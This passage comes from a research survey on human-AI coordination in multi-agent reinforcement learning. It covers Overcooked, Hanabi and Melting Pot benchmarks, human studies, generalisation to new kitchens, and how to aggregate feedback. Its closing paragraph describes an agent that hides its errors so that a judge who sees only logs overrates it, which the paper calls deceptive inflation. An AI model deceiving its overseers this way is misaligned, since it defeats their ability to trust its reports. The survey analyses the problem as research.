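The result is promising but rests on only five methods, so swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. All the tests also rank self-play last, which makes them agree more.

HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 combinations of kitchen and population size, but it may have an unfair advantage because it trains with partners built in much the same way as the test partners. ZSC-Eval also relies, as HSP does, on the designers' list of events.

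Human rankings aren't stable either. In Counter Circuit, *ZSC-Eval*'s participants scored highest with HSP, followed by Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and COLE. The students in *Who is Helping Whom?* scored highest with COLE, followed by MEP, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play, which is nearly the reverse. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the agents. Either way, reproducing one human ranking doesn't show that a test ranks agents correctly.

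### A shared test in Hanabi

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers human proxies for Hanabi that anyone can test an agent with but not download. The researchers first trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. The clones were brittle, scoring zero in about 71% of three-player games among themselves. Further training in self-play, with a penalty like Bakhtin and colleagues' for straying from human play, cut this to 0.27%.

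The improved proxies still play much like the people in the recordings. The two-player versions predict 63% of human moves, compared with 66% and 71% for the original clones, and give hints about as often as people do. Developers can train on 3,079 released games, then register for a single evaluation of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies.

These are some of the first results, out of 25 points:

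| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The proxies themselves | All games | 22.76 | 20.86 |

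Off-Belief Learning, a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners, came first in the two-player game without using any human data. The best response to a clone scored 22.59 when the clone had learned from all the games instead of only the released ones, so human data helps a great deal when there is enough of it. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and dates from early 2025. Tests by Chirra and colleagues suggest that current models would do much better.

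Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing in games with people. Their players also all follow one community's published family of conventions, so a good score is weak evidence of how well an agent would play with a beginner.

A player's skill affects which partner works best. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people played Hanabi with a stranger, who was either one of two agents or a human expert with over 500 hours of practice. Random usernames and artificial delays hid whether the partner was human. Overall, both agents were better partners than the experts. But the experts were clearly better partners for other experts, although each group played few games.

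### Two people and one machine

Nearly all these tests pair one person with one agent, but Sheng and Paleja also tested teams with two people. They recruited 30 participants. Ten each played with one agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Everyone played three kitchens with each of three agents: MEP, GAMMA and a new one. During training, the new agent earned a bonus for actions that made a teammate's useful follow-up more likely, and another when the team's play came to resemble that of high-scoring teams. Participants couldn't talk, and the game waited for everyone to choose an action, so the agent had no advantage in speed.

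People scored significantly higher with the new agent than with either MEP or GAMMA in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In Pipeline, a two-player kitchen where onions have to pass through several steps to reach a pot, they scored 251 with the new agent, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination with three players, the respective scores were 479, 435 and 423.

In a team of two people and one agent, the score also depends on how well the people work with each other. The study had no teams of three people or of two people alone, so it can't show how much the agent contributed. With ten teams, it could easily have missed smaller differences between the agents.

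Sheng and Paleja also ran tests with the language model GPT-5-mini as the partner, giving it an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personality. In two-player Pipeline, the new agent beat MEP by 107% with these partners and by 16% with people. Its lead with ordinary trained partners was 16.5%, so here the less humanlike partners better predicted the result with people.

### Short sessions and paid players

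Studies with people usually take about half an hour. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' study spent 31 minutes on average. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played two 40-second rounds with each agent in each kitchen. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent, which is unusually long but still only about five minutes per agent.

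Short sessions show how people cope with an unfamiliar partner, but not whether they would learn its habits or get tired of always giving way to it. Novelty may also make people more forgiving than they would be after a week. Researchers usually randomise the order of the agents so that practice doesn't favour one of them, but every agent is still new to the participants.

Many participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) used it to recruit 40 people, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73, aged 19 to 72. Prolific offers a wider range of ages than a university does, but payment can narrow what people want from the game. Strouse and colleagues paid a base of \$4 plus 10 cents per dish, and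 the average bonus was \$6.74. Participants who earn more from bonuses than from the base payment have a strong reason to want whatever raises the score, so a study like this is unlikely to find people who would accept fewer dishes for a more considerate partner.

Researchers also leave out some of the most difficult partners. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), which tested a language-model agent, excluded 3 of 71 participants after checking for missing data, passive play and no cooperative behaviour. Some of those people may not have been trying, but an agent in ordinary use will meet passive partners too. Excluding them can change the result, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' study.

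### When ratings and scores disagree

Asking people about an agent can reveal things that the score misses. Siu and colleagues' participants scored about the same with two Hanabi agents but strongly preferred one. However, people can also rate agents too generously. The extended version of *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports that people in Counter Circuit gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to work together, although the agents had ignored at least 70% of those attempts. That average is above the neutral value of 3 (p = .003), but the test treats 169 rounds as independent when each person rated several. The ratings may therefore not differ from neutral, though even a neutral rating would be surprisingly high for agents that ignored most attempts.

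In *ZSC-Eval*, people's rankings of the agents mostly agreed with the scores. But the score was on the screen throughout, and the instructions were to rank agents by performance, so the agreement doesn't show that the score captures what people value in a partner. In Sheng and Paleja's three-member teams, people still trusted their human teammates more than any of the machines.

### Who supplied the human part

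More than 1,200 people played with agents in the studies listed below. But none of the six experiments in which teams learned from judgements of their behaviour is known to have used human judges. The evidence is therefore much better on how people play with trained agents than on how agents learn from people's judgements.

| Experiment | Human part | Who or what supplied it | Real people |
|---|---|---|---:|
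| Mu and colleagues | Judging | Hand-written rules | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Judging | Script written by ChatGPT | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judging | Simulated labels | 0 |
| Bui and colleagues | Judging | Rules, GPT-4o | 0 |
| Lin and colleagues | Judging | Language models, rules | 0 |
| Dai and colleagues | Judging | No human judges reported | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues (M³HF) | Commenting | People, a vision-language model | Not reported |
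| HARP | Regrouping agents | People | Not reported |
| Mattson and colleagues | Demonstrating | The researchers, artificial experts | Researchers only |
| Zhang, Mattson and Brown | Demonstrating | A researcher, artificial experts | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues (Other-Play) | Playing Hanabi | People | 20 |
| Siu and colleagues | Playing Hanabi | People | 29 |
| Hu and Sadigh | Playing Hanabi | People | 10 |
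| Dizdarević and colleagues | Playing Hanabi | Proxies | 0 |
| Bakhtin and colleagues | Playing Diplomacy | People | 62 |
| Carroll and colleagues | Playing Overcooked | People, proxies | 60 |
| Strouse and colleagues | Playing Overcooked | People, proxies | 114 |
| HSP | Playing Overcooked | People, scripts | 60 |
| COLE | Playing Overcooked | People | 130 |
| *Diverse Conventions* | Playing Overcooked | People | 25 |
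| *ZSC-Eval* | Playing Overcooked | People, proxies, reward-built partners | 145 |
| GAMMA | Playing Overcooked | People | 80 |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | Playing Overcooked | People | 119 |
| *CooT* | Playing Overcooked | People | 36 |
| *Online Adversarial Training* | Playing Overcooked | People | 40 |
| *Dual Process Theory* | Playing Overcooked | People | 68 |
| *Who is Helping Whom?* | Playing Overcooked | People, proxies, a script | 36 |
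| State blocking | Playing Overcooked | People | 40 |
| Partner-aware skills | Playing Overcooked | People | 19 |
| *NestRL* | Playing a kitchen game | People | 25 |
| Sheng and Paleja | Playing Overcooked | People, GPT-5-mini | 30 |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | Playing Overcooked | People | 73 |

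## Do the trained policies work with new partners in new environments?

A household robot has to help people it has never met in homes it has never seen. Research on coordination has mostly focused on unfamiliar partners rather than unfamiliar environments. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, researchers have written more than 700 papers about unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, but they trained agents in more than a few kitchens in only a handful of them.

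The partner and the environment can each be familiar or new, which gives four cases:

- **Familiar partner, familiar environment.** The agent plays where it trained, with its training partner.
- **New partner, familiar environment.** Nearly all the human studies described so far belong here.
- **Familiar partner, new environment.** Two copies of an agent play in a kitchen that neither has seen.
- **New partner, new environment.** This is the household robot's situation.

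An agent that can cope with a new partner or a new environment may still fail when it faces both at once. In a familiar kitchen, it may have learned that a partner who stops at a corner is waiting for it to pass, but in a new kitchen it first has to find the narrow places.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Fictitious Co-Play varies the partner and keeps the kitchen fixed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, do the opposite. If $S(\pi,\pi',m)$ is the score that policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ earn together in kitchen $m$, the two objectives are

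$$J_{\text{partners}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k\sim\mathcal P}\big[S(\pi,\pi_k,m)\big],\qquad J_{\text{CEC}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M}\big[S(\pi,\pi,m)\big]$$

In Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), the agent only ever plays with a copy of itself, but in a different kitchen each time.

Jha and colleagues use a small game to illustrate how varying the environment can help agents work with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they stand on opposite green squares. If the squares never move, one pair may learn "red goes up, blue goes down" and another pair the reverse. Agents from the two pairs then get in each other's way. If the squares and starting positions change every episode, a rule like "red goes up" stops working, so the agents have to pay attention to where things are. When paired, CEC agents from separate training runs scored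 0.931 out of 1 on the fixed version, which they had never trained on. A pair that responded perfectly would score 0.955.

The benefit was much smaller when the game had more solutions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that the agents could earn points on either colour. CEC's score with new partners fell to 0.404 on the fixed version, and from 0.966 to 0.446 on new versions. The latter is a drop of more than half, though they call it a "slight performance reduction". CEC still did better than Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 0.251 on the fixed version. Varied environments seem to discourage habits tied to a particular place, but two strangers still have no way to know which colour to choose, the same difficulty as in the lever game.

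For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, ingredients and cooks at random, and sometimes rotates the result 90 degrees. It leaves out the original arrangements, which serve as tests. In cross-play on those five kitchens, CEC averaged about 131 points and beat agents that had trained in them. On 100 other generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play scored zero, as did agents trained with E3T, a method in which the practice partner is a copy of the agent that sometimes acts at random.

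Eighty people then played with the agents, half of them in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Unlike CEC, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had trained in the test kitchen. CEC still scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001). It scored lower than E3T, but people rated it above E3T overall, and it collided with them less often than any other agent. A version of CEC with some extra training in the test kitchen was rated significantly higher than E3T (p < .01).

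Jha and colleagues conclude that varied tasks teach agents "general norms", such as keeping out of a partner's way, but the agents may just have encountered more states in training. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents followed a fixed route, clockwise in one training run and anticlockwise in another, while CEC agents moved around the whole kitchen. Gessler and colleagues traced most failures in Overcooked to states missing from training, and CEC includes many of those states. A better test of norms would use a custom that earns the agent no extra points, such as letting the person with the soup go first. All the participants were fluent English speakers, and Jha and colleagues note that cultural habits can affect both how people play and how they rate a partner.

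### Many kitchens and many partners

Simple ways of varying both partners and environments during training can fail. When Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T by making half of the partner's actions random, the cross-play score on the five original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that combining noisy partners with changing kitchens requires larger networks and longer training.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* had more success by choosing which combinations of partner and kitchen to practise. The practice partners are earlier versions of the agent. The method keeps a list of difficult kitchens for each partner and favours the partner with the lowest score in any of them. Twenty students played with the resulting agent and three others in five unseen kitchens, and the new agent scored highest in all but the hardest. The other agents all came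 from research on choosing training environments, so the study doesn't show how the method compares with methods built around varied partners.

Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), the method proposed in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varies kitchens and partners in two stages:

1. Train several agents separately with CEC. Each plays with copies of itself across many kitchens and can develop its own habits. Save early, middle and late versions of each.
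2. Freeze these agents and train a new one with them, drawing both a partner and a kitchen at random for each episode.

The second stage used six of the agents from the first, and two more were kept for testing. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next. It compresses the game so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$, and uses this with its own action $a_t$ to predict the next state. The full objective is

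$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M,\;\pi_k\sim\mathcal P}\big[S(\pi,\pi_k,m)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of prediction. The next state depends partly on what the partner does. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the agent has to predict whether the pot will soon contain one more. It can do this well only if $z_t$ includes information about the partner.

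### Testing all four cases

The CECP researchers tested all four cases in a foraging game. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stay at the same goal. In a new environment, the goals are in places the researchers left out of training.

Every method did well with familiar partners in familiar environments. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. CEC handled the new positions, but its score dropped with a new partner. When both the partner and the environment were new, only CECP did well, and CEC scored about half as much.

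This result suggests that varied environments alone don't give agents habits that new partners share. The foraging game has two equally good goals, much like the game with green and pink squares, and separately trained CEC agents evidently developed different ways of choosing between them. CECP's agent had encountered several of those ways in training.

In Overcooked, the researchers trained the older methods separately in each of the five original kitchens but excluded those kitchens when training CEC and CECP. CECP still had the highest average score in cross-play and with human proxies. On 100 unseen generated kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed, and CECP beat CEC.

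In the human study, 73 people each played 200 steps with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, which included CEC and Fictitious Co-Play. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can work with a new person in a kitchen it hasn't trained in.

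However, the study left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people, and GAMMA, which had done well in Counter Circuit. CECP also takes seven times as much training as a single CEC agent, because it trains six practice partners and the final agent for about three billion steps each.

It also isn't clear how much the varied partners contributed. The researchers found that cross-play scores fell without next-state prediction, but they didn't test a CEC agent with prediction added. Such an agent might have matched some of CECP's gains without practice partners.

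CECP's agent mainly seems to learn how skilled its partner is. A simple classifier could predict from $z_t$ whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent used this information sensibly in one Coordination Ring situation, where it held an onion and could add it to a nearer pot that needed two more or a farther pot that needed one. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, since the partner would probably bring the last onion. With a beginner, it tended to complete the farther pot itself, so that at least one soup started cooking. The researchers acknowledge that $z_t$ captures broad skill better than a partner's specific intentions, so an agent like this might adjust well to a beginner but still misread an expert with an unusual plan.

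### Giving the agent a list of sub-tasks

Designers can also help an agent cope with new kitchens by telling it the parts of the job. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) divide their agent into a manager and a worker. The manager picks a sub-task from a list of 12, such as "put an onion in a pot" or "serve the soup", and the worker chooses the individual moves. The worker learns from a reward of 1 for completing the right sub-task and −1 for completing a wrong one, while the manager learns from the soups delivered.

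They added this structure to two existing methods and trained every agent for 48 hours on the same type of processor. In the original kitchens, the test partners were an unfamiliar self-play agent, a human proxy and an agent that moved at random. In the altered kitchens, each made by swapping two tiles in an original, the agents played with copies of themselves.

| Agent | Original kitchens, unfamiliar partners | Altered kitchens, copy of itself |
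|---|---:|---:|
| Trained with a clone of human play | 102.5 | 10.6 |
| The same, with sub-tasks | 151.6 | 111.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 133.0 | 8.7 |
| The same, with sub-tasks | 157.0 | 127.3 |

With unfamiliar partners, sub-tasks raised the score by 48% for the agent trained with a clone and by 18% for Fictitious Co-Play. People also scored at least 18% higher with the sub-task agents in the original kitchens. The 47 people who tested the two clone-trained agents preferred the sub-task version in 58% of cases, and the 24 who tested the two Fictitious Co-Play agents preferred it in 65%.

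In the altered kitchens, agents with sub-tasks scored more than ten times as high as agents without them. But the agents without sub-tasks delivered only about one soup every two rounds, so almost any working agent would have scored many times higher. The absolute gain of five or six soups a round is more informative, and it is still large. The exception was the altered version of Forced Coordination, the kitchen in which the cooks most need each other. There, the agents with sub-tasks delivered only about one soup a round.

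The designers also built part of the adaptation into the worker's input, which marks the places where each sub-task can be completed, such as every pot with room for an onion. When a pot moves, its mark moves too, so the worker doesn't have to find the pot on its own. This is practical for Overcooked, but a new game would need a new list of sub-tasks and new marks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested new partners and new kitchens separately, but never together.

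### Kitchens with unfamiliar walls

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a much harder test. Agents can train in any number of generated kitchens, but the generator doesn't reuse the test kitchens' walls. The tests use the five original kitchens and 32 others, including mirrored, rotated and narrowed versions of a simple square room.

The agents did badly even when their partners were copies of themselves. The best method in the 2025 revision of the benchmark was PAIRED, which uses another network that learns to design the training kitchens. It averaged 13.1 points on the five original kitchens and delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of rounds, while agents that had trained in those kitchens averaged 216.8 points. The other three methods averaged less than 5 points. With unfamiliar partners, the PAIRED agent often did only slightly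 better than an agent that moved at random.

The training kitchens were part of the problem. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to solve, and the automatic designers tended to produce simple, open rooms where the cooks rarely need to coordinate. So the scores show that these training methods didn't teach agents to coordinate in unfamiliar kitchens, but don't rule out that other methods could.

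Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained CEC agents and tested them on the 32 extra kitchens. They averaged 0.46 points, or roughly one soup every 43 rounds, whereas the same method had averaged 131 on the original five. The gap most likely arises because CEC's generator reuses the walls of the original kitchens, so its agents had practised in rooms of exactly those shapes, with the pots and ingredients in other places. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and details of the retraining may have lowered the score, but they are unlikely to explain all of so large a gap.

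CECP uses the same generator and has no reported results for kitchens with unfamiliar walls. Its success with people therefore shows that an agent can work with them in a rearranged version of a kitchen it knows. It is still unknown whether it can do so in a different kitchen.

### Larger groups with mixed motives

Melting Pot, a set of games for groups of agents, tests agents with new partners in more varied social situations, but in familiar environments. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the physical surroundings, so that a poor score reflects difficulty interacting with the other players. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, players have their own rewards, which partly conflict.

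*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with four of these games, each for 7 to 16 players. Entrants trained agents without knowing how many of their agents would play in each test. In some tests, most players were copies of the entrant's agents, while in others most were unfamiliar players. One agent that takes more than its share may do little damage, but if every player does the same, the shared resource can run out.

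Twenty-three teams reached the final, which tested them in 51 situations they hadn't seen, and eight beat the best earlier method. However, the winner used hand-written rules tailored to each game, and the score counted only what the entrant's own agents earned. High-scoring agents often left the other players badly off. In one recorded game, two of them eliminated the only stranger and then shared its territory.

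*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later found that the top entries were more likely to score well in situations that didn't require cooperation. Trivedi and colleagues describe Melting Pot as still unsolved. The organisers moved on to language-model agents for the 2024 contest, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes.

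### How new is a new environment?

"New environment" means something different in each of these tests:

| Test | What was new in the environment | Partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC, human study | Positions of pots and ingredients | People | Beat Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T |
| CECP, human study | Positions of pots and ingredients | People | Beat all five other agents |
| *Automatic Curriculum Design* | Unseen kitchens | People | Best in four of five kitchens |
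| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | Two swapped tiles | Copy of itself | 112 and 127 points |
| Ruhdorfer and colleagues, best method | Walls and positions | Copy of itself | 13 points on the five original kitchens |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Nothing | Unfamiliar agents | 8 of 23 teams beat the best earlier method |

The game itself stayed the same in all the kitchen tests. CEC and CECP define their environments as sharing the same actions, rules and reward, and differing only in how an episode starts, such as where the pot is. The experiments didn't try a new recipe, a third cook or a stove that burns the soup, which would change more than the starting state. An agent that does well in 100 unseen kitchens has therefore learned to make onion soup in many kitchen layouts, which is a much narrower skill than cooperation in general.

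### Does what people teach carry over?

These methods train agents to maximise the score, not on people's judgements or advice, and people only test the result. There appears to be no published test of whether a team that has learned from human feedback still behaves as people want after its members, size or task change. The reward models appear not to have been tested under these changes either. The field is young, and Bui and colleagues describe learning from human feedback with several agents as "still underexplored".

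There is a good argument that reward models should transfer better than policies. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, points out that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward may still describe the goal correctly. For example, if someone moves the pot in a cooking task, a policy of walking three steps left no longer works, but the agent can learn a new one from the same reward for making soup.

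With a team, the argument is weaker, because a learned reward may depend on who was on the team. Team-level labels don't determine how the reward is divided among teammates, so a reward model may happen to give all the points for a soup to the second cook. If a person then replaces the second cook, and the first cook trains on its own share of the reward, the first cook earns nothing for helping with soup.

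The method of Mu and colleagues avoids that problem by asking a separate judge about each agent, but each reward model takes the whole team's actions as input, so a network built for three agents cannot accept a fourth agent's action. Even with the same number of agents, an unfamiliar teammate may behave in ways that no judge has assessed.

O-MAPL, the method of Bui and colleagues, has no separate reward model to reuse. Its learned values combine the reward with what usually happens next, so they become wrong if the pot moves, even though people still want the same thing. In principle, designers could recover the reward from the values learned in the old kitchen and retrain the team in the new one, but errors in the values would carry over into the reward.

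Written advice may transfer more easily. In M³HF, the reward for sending the red chef to the onion depends on the distance between them, so it still applies if the onion is somewhere else, but not if the new team has no red chef or the new recipe has no onion.

One possible compromise, from work on single agents, is to train a reward model on earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a few comparisons, as *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) does. For a team, those comparisons could focus on what has changed, such as the new member's behaviour.

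### An experiment that would settle it

Such an experiment should use a preference that the score doesn't already reward, because otherwise an agent that is simply good at cooking would seem to have remembered the feedback. One suitable rule is that a cook must keep out of a narrow passage while its partner carries soup through it, even if this takes more time. A script can count violations, but the training labels should come from people.

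Several people would compare 2,000 pairs of clips from a few kitchens. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, this would take less than three hours of judging in total. Researchers would then test six agents in kitchens with unfamiliar walls:

1. An agent trained only on the score.
2. The agent trained with feedback in the old kitchens, unchanged.
3. A new agent trained in the new kitchens with the old reward model.
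4. The same, after 50 new comparisons have updated the reward model.
5. A new agent whose reward model comes from those 50 comparisons alone.
6. A new agent whose reward model comes from 2,000 comparisons in the new kitchens, to show what is achievable.

Agents 3 to 6 would train on the score as well as the learned reward. All six would play with familiar partners, unfamiliar agents and people, in old and new kitchens. Researchers would report violations and soups separately, since an agent that stands in a corner never blocks the passage but also makes no soup. Later rounds could add a third cook or change the recipe, one at a time, so that researchers could tell which change caused a failure.

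If agent 2 broke the rule in new kitchens but agent 3 kept it, the reward model would have transferred but the policy would not have. If agent 3 kept the rule with familiar partners but broke it with people, the reward model had probably learned the original team's habits along with the rule. If agent 4 did no better than agent 5, the original 2,000 comparisons would not have helped in the new kitchens, and people would have to teach the team from scratch each time it moved.

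## Does satisfying the feedback make a team aligned?

A team can do exactly what its feedback rewards and still disappoint people. The agents may settle on a poor way of working together, people may disagree about what they want, or those who gave the feedback may not have seen everything that mattered.

### A stable outcome can be a poor one

Suppose two agents each choose A or B and share this reward:

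| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| First agent chooses B | 0 | 5 |

Both agents choosing B is a Nash equilibrium because either agent would cut the reward from 5 to 0 by switching alone. The same is true of both cooks going anticlockwise in the corridor. An algorithm that improves one agent at a time never leaves such an equilibrium, because both agents would have to switch at once. *ACPO* (2026) points out that an equilibrium reached in this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best outcome. Both choosing B would remain an equilibrium even if both choosing A paid 10,000.

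The agents' final choices depend on their starting policies. An agent does better with A only if its partner chooses A more than a third of the time. If each agent starts with a random probability of choosing A, and both then follow the gradient of the expected reward, about 22% of pairs end up at B. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a similar game, in which agents earn 5, 10 or 20 for matching on one of three choices. When the agents started out leaning towards the choice worth 5, those trained with two established algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, quickly settled on it.

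Agents may also prefer a poor outcome because it depends less on their partner's exact choice. Suppose B comes in three versions, and the agents earn 5 whichever versions they choose. With a partner that picks randomly among the four options, A earns 10 a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average, while each version of B earns 3.75. Both agents therefore increasingly choose B. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces this problem on a small grid and reduces it by making agents give more weight to good outcomes when they update. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the fact that all agents prefer the same equilibrium in games without conflicts of interest. Its method earned higher returns than seven other algorithms. But optimism is risky with human partners, since an agent that chooses A because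 it expects its partner to do the same earns nothing with a person who is used to choosing B.

This problem makes several guarantees for learning from feedback less useful. Zhang and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, and the first two algorithms in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* are also designed to find one. Both agents choosing B is a Nash equilibrium. The idealised procedure of Mu and colleagues would also stop there, because it shows each judge a change by one agent. Each judge would see a clip in which one agent switches to A and the team earns nothing, and would rightly reject the change.

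One remedy is to ask about changes by several agents at once, but the number of questions grows quickly. With five agents and six actions each, a one-step game has 25 possible changes by one agent, 250 by two agents, and 7,775 by any number of agents.

Team-level labels need fewer questions if the clips include both outcomes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer the clip worth 10 to the clip worth 5 more than 99% of the time. However, even a perfect reward model only gives the agents the table above, and they can still get stuck at B. The learning algorithm therefore has to change too, for example by updating the agents jointly, as *ACPO* does. A person who knows that A is better could also tell both agents to choose it, much as Hu and Sadigh used a written instruction to pick a convention.

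### Adding up what different people want

So far, we have assumed that everyone wants the same thing. If people disagree, designers could learn a separate reward from each person's feedback and add the rewards together. But as with the judges in Mu and colleagues' work, comparisons alone don't put the rewards on a common scale.

Suppose Ann prefers clips in which the agent makes every delivery and picks them 73% of the time. Ben prefers clips in which the person makes some, and picks those 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives Ann's favourite a lead of 1.0 and Ben's a lead of 4.6, so adding the two favours Ben's. But these leads measure how consistently each of them answered. Ben may just have paid more attention, while Ann may care more about the result.

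Designers could choose a rule that doesn't depend on the scales. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes work that combines people's interests through welfare or bargaining objectives. A simple welfare objective is the sum, and the best-known bargaining objective is the product of what each person gains. Suppose plan X is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben, while plan Y is worth 4 to each:

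| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Chosen plan |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | X |
| Sum, with Ben's scale ten times larger | 19 | 44 | Y |
| Product | 9 | 16 | Y |
| Product, with Ben's scale ten times larger | 90 | 160 | Y |

The product gives the same answer on either scale, but somebody still has to choose a zero point for each person, such as what that person would have without the robot.

Pooling everyone's labels into a single reward model hides disagreement between judges. If 60% of judges prefer one style and 40% prefer another, the model scores the first only 0.4 higher, but an agent that maximises the reward will choose it every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can amplify biases in the preference data in this way. It also describes proposals to train a separate reward model for each group of people.

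### Training on votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a policy to win votes from people whose interests conflicted. In each round of an investment game, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

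If the rule divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes brings that player back only 0.4 coins. The group gains from contributions, but each player earns more by keeping the coins. Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. Record people playing the game, and train neural networks to imitate them.
2. Give these virtual players a vote, based on how much they received relative to their starting coins.
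3. Use reinforcement learning to find a rule that wins as many of these votes as possible.
4. Let new groups of people play under this rule and a rival one, then vote. Use the new data to improve the virtual players, and repeat.

The chance that a rule would govern the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote strategically. These are the results with real voters:

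| Rival to the learned rule | Voters | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal shares for everyone | 776 | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained with simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 736 | 57.2% |
| People trained as referees and paid £2 per vote | 244 | 62.4% |

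The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. It did worst against the third rival in the most unequal games, where the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each. Its share there was 47.4%, not reliably different from a tie.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can ignore a minority's interests. The rule trained with self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, but the rich player then stopped contributing and everyone lost out. So the rich player was protected partly because the others needed its coins. In a team where the minority has nothing to withhold, a policy trained on votes could neglect the minority without hurting the majority.

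This is better evidence about collective approval than simulated judges could provide, because thousands of real people voted. But Koster and colleagues used virtual votes to train a single policy that sets rules for people. The study doesn't show whether a team of learning agents could be trained the same way.

*Deep mechanism design* (2025), by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, reviews related work on auctions and taxes. Other researchers want a policy that can adapt to each person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses control tasks in which the feedback comes from anonymous users whose aims may conflict. This approach suits a robot that works with one person at a time, but a robot sharing a kitchen with two people can't give way to both.

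People may also exaggerate once they know how their answers will be combined. If designers average ratings out of 10, someone who thinks a plan deserves a 7 has a reason to give it a 10. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* therefore treats disagreement partly as a problem of designing rules under which people gain nothing by misstating their views.

### What the judges can't see

Judges who see only part of the behaviour may reward an agent for looking good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this for a single agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer while the judge sees only a log of the results. If the agent hides its errors, the judge overestimates its performance, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The agent may also fill the log with details the judge would rather not read, to keep the judge from underestimating it. The paper calls this overjustification.

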